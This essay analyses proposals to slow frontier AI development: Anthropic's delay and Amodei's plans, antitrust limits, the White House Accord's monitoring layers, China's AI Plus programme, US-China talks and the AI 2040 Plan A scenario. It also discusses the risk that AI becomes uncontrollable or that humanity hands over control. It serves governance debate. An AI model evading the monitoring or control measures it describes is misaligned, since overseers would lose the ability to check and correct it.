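Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model shows how little one company can achieve. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, the delay uses almost half its lead.

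Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but continued its research. The rest of the world gains far less time than that. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

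A short delay can also make a model safer. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. But these improvements protect only Anthropic's models, and a less careful company could overtake it.

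Countries face the same problem as AI labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat.

An enforcer can change this by making it costly to break a promise. Let K be what a company gains by breaking a rule, q the chance that inspectors catch it, and F the penalty, which it pays on top of losing the gain. Keeping the rule is the better choice if

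q × F > (1 − q) × K.

Suppose cheating would earn a company $2 billion. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of just over $2 billion is enough to deter it. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $18 billion. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no penalty except embarrassment, so companies will probably keep such promises only while they have little to gain by breaking them.

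### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed a way out in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
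2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Embedded evaluators make it more likely that somebody will notice a broken promise, but they can't punish the company, so the second step has to supply the penalty.

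### The competition-law obstacle

An agreement between companies to slow down AI development could be illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a good defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

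The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk, but its rivals don't have to follow. It is easier to defend an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. A formal agreement among the companies is riskiest, because the commitments and checks that would make it work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

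Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but he thinks one is unlikely soon. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested smaller steps, including legal protection for specific kinds of safety cooperation and new guidance from the competition authorities.

Others doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Altman says OpenAI doesn't have to wait for one before it works on safety, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Their doubt is reasonable for much safety work, because a company can improve its own safeguards without an agreement that limits output. For agreements on when to stop training, Congress should grant a narrow exemption, since companies could use a general one to coordinate on prices.

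### Amodei's outline for a US law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and provide a way to hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

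The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

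The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants and would do little for displaced workers, since a government can't build a retraining system in five months. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research than judge each model separately.

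Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Letting states exceed the minimum is sensible because some have moved faster than Congress. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI urged AI companies to coordinate their pace until they solve the main safety problems.

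A testing law also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which a government centre must evaluate each model but can't block its release. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. If companies release 15 models a year and a team needs six weeks to test each one, a single team can finish only eight, and the other seven would be released untested. The law should therefore extend the deadline until the tests are complete, and Congress should fund enough teams to avoid long queues.

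### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and use.
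- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company also aims to have held a board committee meeting. But nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

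The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In the formula, it may raise q while leaving F close to zero. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. The four layers cover only model safety, so a company could comply fully while its customers replaced half their staff in a year.

The accord is still useful if the auditors publish their findings, which would give Congress evidence about which controls work. A later law could make those controls compulsory. The government already has a task force to follow up on the promises. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. Its chair is the director of national intelligence, which suits it better to questions about cyberattacks than to questions about jobs or schools.

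### Gates's cross-agency bodies

Bill Gates wants national bodies that work across agencies. AI makes such bodies more useful because its effects rarely stay within one department's responsibilities. If hospitals automate their offices, the labour department has to prepare for more unemployment claims, the health department has to check that patients still get appointments, and the cybersecurity agency has to protect the new systems.

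Oren Etzioni's objection that existing agencies can do the job is partly right. These agencies have inspectors, legal powers and experience that a new body would take years to acquire. The United States paired a national coordinator with existing agencies to fix the year 2000 problem, and a similar arrangement could work for AI if the coordinator had the power to trigger agency action. For example, if retraining queues in a region passed the legal limit, the coordinator would order the labour department to open more places, and the department would have to do so or explain its refusal to the legislature.

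A coordinator without the power to issue orders would mainly hold meetings. That power also has to come with funding, because an order to open 5,000 training places achieves nothing if nobody pays for them.

### China's AI Plus programme

China's government directs adoption much more openly. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, launched "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to have an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

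It is hard to say how well the programme is working, partly because the State Council didn't define the usage rate precisely. China's official internet survey counted about 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and roughly 600 million at the end of 2025. Growth was faster in the first half of 2025, before the programme started, than in the second half, which included its launch. The number of people who have used a chatbot is also weak evidence of whether factories have reorganised their work.

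The State Council told officials to assess the risk to employment, support training in AI skills and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. But it set numbers and dates only for adoption, not for displaced workers or training places. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that replacing a worker with AI was not in itself a lawful reason for dismissal. Such rulings don't help young people find a first job, and in the month the programme began, 18.9% of China's 16- to 24-year-olds outside education were unemployed.

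AI Plus is therefore mainly a plan to adopt AI quickly. A government that directs adoption could just as easily direct preparation for its effects, for instance by letting a province raise its adoption target only when displaced workers there find new jobs within nine months. Without a second target like this, local officials have a reason to install AI quickly, even if nobody uses it well, and little reason to report the harm.

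### Agreements between the US and China

A country can slow down alone only for about as long as its lead lasts. The US lead may be only about three months, based on Raschka's estimate of how far the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, trails the closed ones. Amodei supports measures to hold back China's progress. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the American lead, but it would have to become several times longer to allow a delay of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and therefore probably an international agreement.

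The US and China have begun talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said in its account of the meeting that AI should be "always under human control".

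A channel for communicating about incidents is useful even between rival governments, because each wants to know whether a cyberattack came from the other or from an AI system that nobody had ordered to attack. Such a channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models to a common standard before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weak on verification, because satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or serving office workers.

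Gates proposes a new international organisation, modelled partly on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets standards and audits countries, but it can't ground an airline. National governments impose the penalties. The US, for example, can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if that country's safety oversight falls short. An AI organisation could work the same way, with members refusing to buy AI models from countries that failed its audits. This penalty would matter much less to a country with a large market of its own, such as China, than to one that depended on exporting AI.

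### AI 2040: Plan A

The fullest published plan is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommended in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group expects AI companies to build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and doubts that anyone will be able to control them. It also expects no company to slow down enough on its own. The group wrote the plan as a year-by-year scenario because it thinks most AI proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

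The main steps are:

1. In 2029 the US and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.
2. All AI research becomes public. Governments can see what every developer is doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
3. Governments cap the total computing power available for AI. Companies buy and sell permits to use it, in the same way that factories in some countries trade permits to emit carbon. Limits on new algorithms stop companies from getting around the cap.
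4. People use AI widely, except in the riskiest fields, such as research on AI itself.
5. Countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which an attack on each other's AI data centres is the ultimate deterrent against breaking the agreement.
6. Companies in several countries advance slowly together and reach superintelligence in 2040.

Verification is the hardest part. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret data centre. If a secret project takes three years, they have a 49% chance of finding it in time, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would deter it. If better algorithms shorten the project to one year, the chance drops to 20% and the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. This explains why Plan A limits algorithms as well as computers. Public research helps inspectors know what to look for, but it also gives cheats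 the best methods.

The plan's economics depend on extraordinary growth. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, which summarises the plan and its critics, the economy grows by 50% in 2032, and governments capture much of the gain by selling permits and share it through a citizen's dividend. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the post that launched the plan, quoted a footnote in which the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. That would require growth of roughly 70% a year for ten years.

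Such growth makes generous support affordable. A basic income of $1,000 a month costs 9.5% of GDP in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. It would cost only 4.2% after two years of 50% annual growth, but still 9% after two years of 3% annual growth, and permits would be unlikely to raise that much.

### Objections to Plan A

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that years of central authority over computing power and research would be too heavy-handed to leave room for experiments. He also doubts that AI will spread so fast, that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, or that permit sales alone could pay for a larger welfare state.

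His first objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Selling permits lets companies decide which uses are worth the price, so officials don't need the local knowledge that Hayek thought they could never have. But officials who limit algorithms have to judge which lines of research are dangerous before anyone has pursued them, and they could easily block a useful method or miss a harmful one.

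Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, there would be the kind of sudden jump that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause, because companies would have far more computers than before and could then run better algorithms on them. If computing power doubled every year for five years, a company that then left the deal would have 32 times as much as when the deal began. A lower cap on computing power would reduce this danger but also give up more of the benefits.

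The timing may also be wrong. Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled the feedback from using AI to build AI and found that returns are rising but still too low for progress to keep accelerating on its own. If returns stay too low, the world would have much longer to prepare and less need for such drastic controls. By contrast, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan anyone has set out in detail, presumably because people would keep using AI so widely under it.

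A reader named Tóth Csaba argued that the politics are the weakest part of the plan. It depends on American leaders accepting by about 2028 that superintelligence is dangerous, and Tóth thought a government that did so would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands.

The AI Futures Project has two main answers to such doubts. First, it asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing alternatives, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. Second, it has fallback plans. In December, Lifland argued that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

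The first answer is a fair reply to critics who offer no alternative, but it doesn't meet Krier's objection, because a government could adopt the public research and incident reports without giving anyone control over research. The second leaves a large risk that companies and voters won't tolerate a pause while talks drag on. Plan A is much more useful as a list of what an international agreement would have to include than as a forecast of how one would work.

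### Which level can do what

| Arrangement | What it can deliver alone | What needs a further level |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Embedded evaluators, more safety staff, early warnings to hospitals and other users | Any delay long enough to cost it its lead |
| Several companies | Common tests and shared incident reports | An agreed pause, which needs a law to make it legal and enforce it |
| One government | Retraining, income support, limits on automation, staged use in public services, power to block a release | A slowdown in AI development that lasts longer than the country's lead |
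| State-directed adoption | Fast and orderly use in public bodies and state firms | Honest reports of harm, which need courts or journalists that officials don't control |
| Two or more states | A hotline, bans on a few dangerous uses, common standards | A speed limit, which needs inspections and a penalty that every party believes in |

Most preparation for deployment doesn't require a treaty. A government can fund training or run hospital emergency drills whatever China does. International agreement matters mainly for governing how fast developers build the most powerful models, and for taxes or limits that companies could escape by moving abroad.

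### How authority fails

An enforcer strong enough to hold companies to a plan can also do harm, and the companies may come to control it. The US created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways. Half a century later the commission was also regulating lorries, and it spent decades keeping new haulage firms out of the market.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a similar danger in Amodei's proposals, which came from the company winning the race and preparing to go public. A waiting period is less open to this criticism than a licence, since it holds back the leader's newest model while others catch up. If no new company qualified under the rules for several years, that would be an early sign of capture. To prevent capture, the law should exempt models well below the danger threshold and require officials to wait before taking jobs at companies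 they regulated.

Authority can also concentrate in too few hands. The AI Futures Project fears that whoever controls the first superintelligences could in effect rule the world. An office that decides who gets computing power would also be tempting to seize. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted some models and released others selectively, "with few rules or transparency" according to Fortune (2026). Exceptions without published reasons are a warning sign. One body should write the rules, another should apply them, and a court should hear appeals within days. Governments should also auction permits so that officials cannot use them to reward friends.

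Temporary controls often stay in place. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. US law requires a renewal each year, but the president who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them. An emergency limit on AI could persist in the same way. A first renewal that repeats the original reasons, with no new evidence, should worry people. The safeguard is an end date that only a legislative vote can extend, after an independent body has reported on whether the danger remains.

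Some decisions may bind people who never agreed to them. The six companies settled the accord's deadlines in a meeting with officials, and the public first learned of them from a news report. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) raises a deeper objection to plans that end with people handing control of the future to AI, and names *AI 2040* as the most concrete account of such a handover. It is hard to see where most of humanity would consent. Gates similarly told Pringle's readers that AI raises questions "too consequential to leave to a small group of technologists".

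An early sign of this failure is that companies set the deadlines for public decisions. Legislatures should vote separately on every step that people couldn't later reverse. For example, a vote in 2029 to slow down AI development wouldn't authorise anyone to build superintelligence in 2040.

Finally, countries may sign agreements that nobody can check. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and after signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

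It is an early warning sign when negotiators keep postponing the details of inspection. A government should ask for a trial inspection of one data centre on each side before it relies on a promise. If inspectors can't tell what the computers there are doing, the two countries should start with something they can count, such as the advanced chips at each site, and keep their own defences in place until the inspections work.
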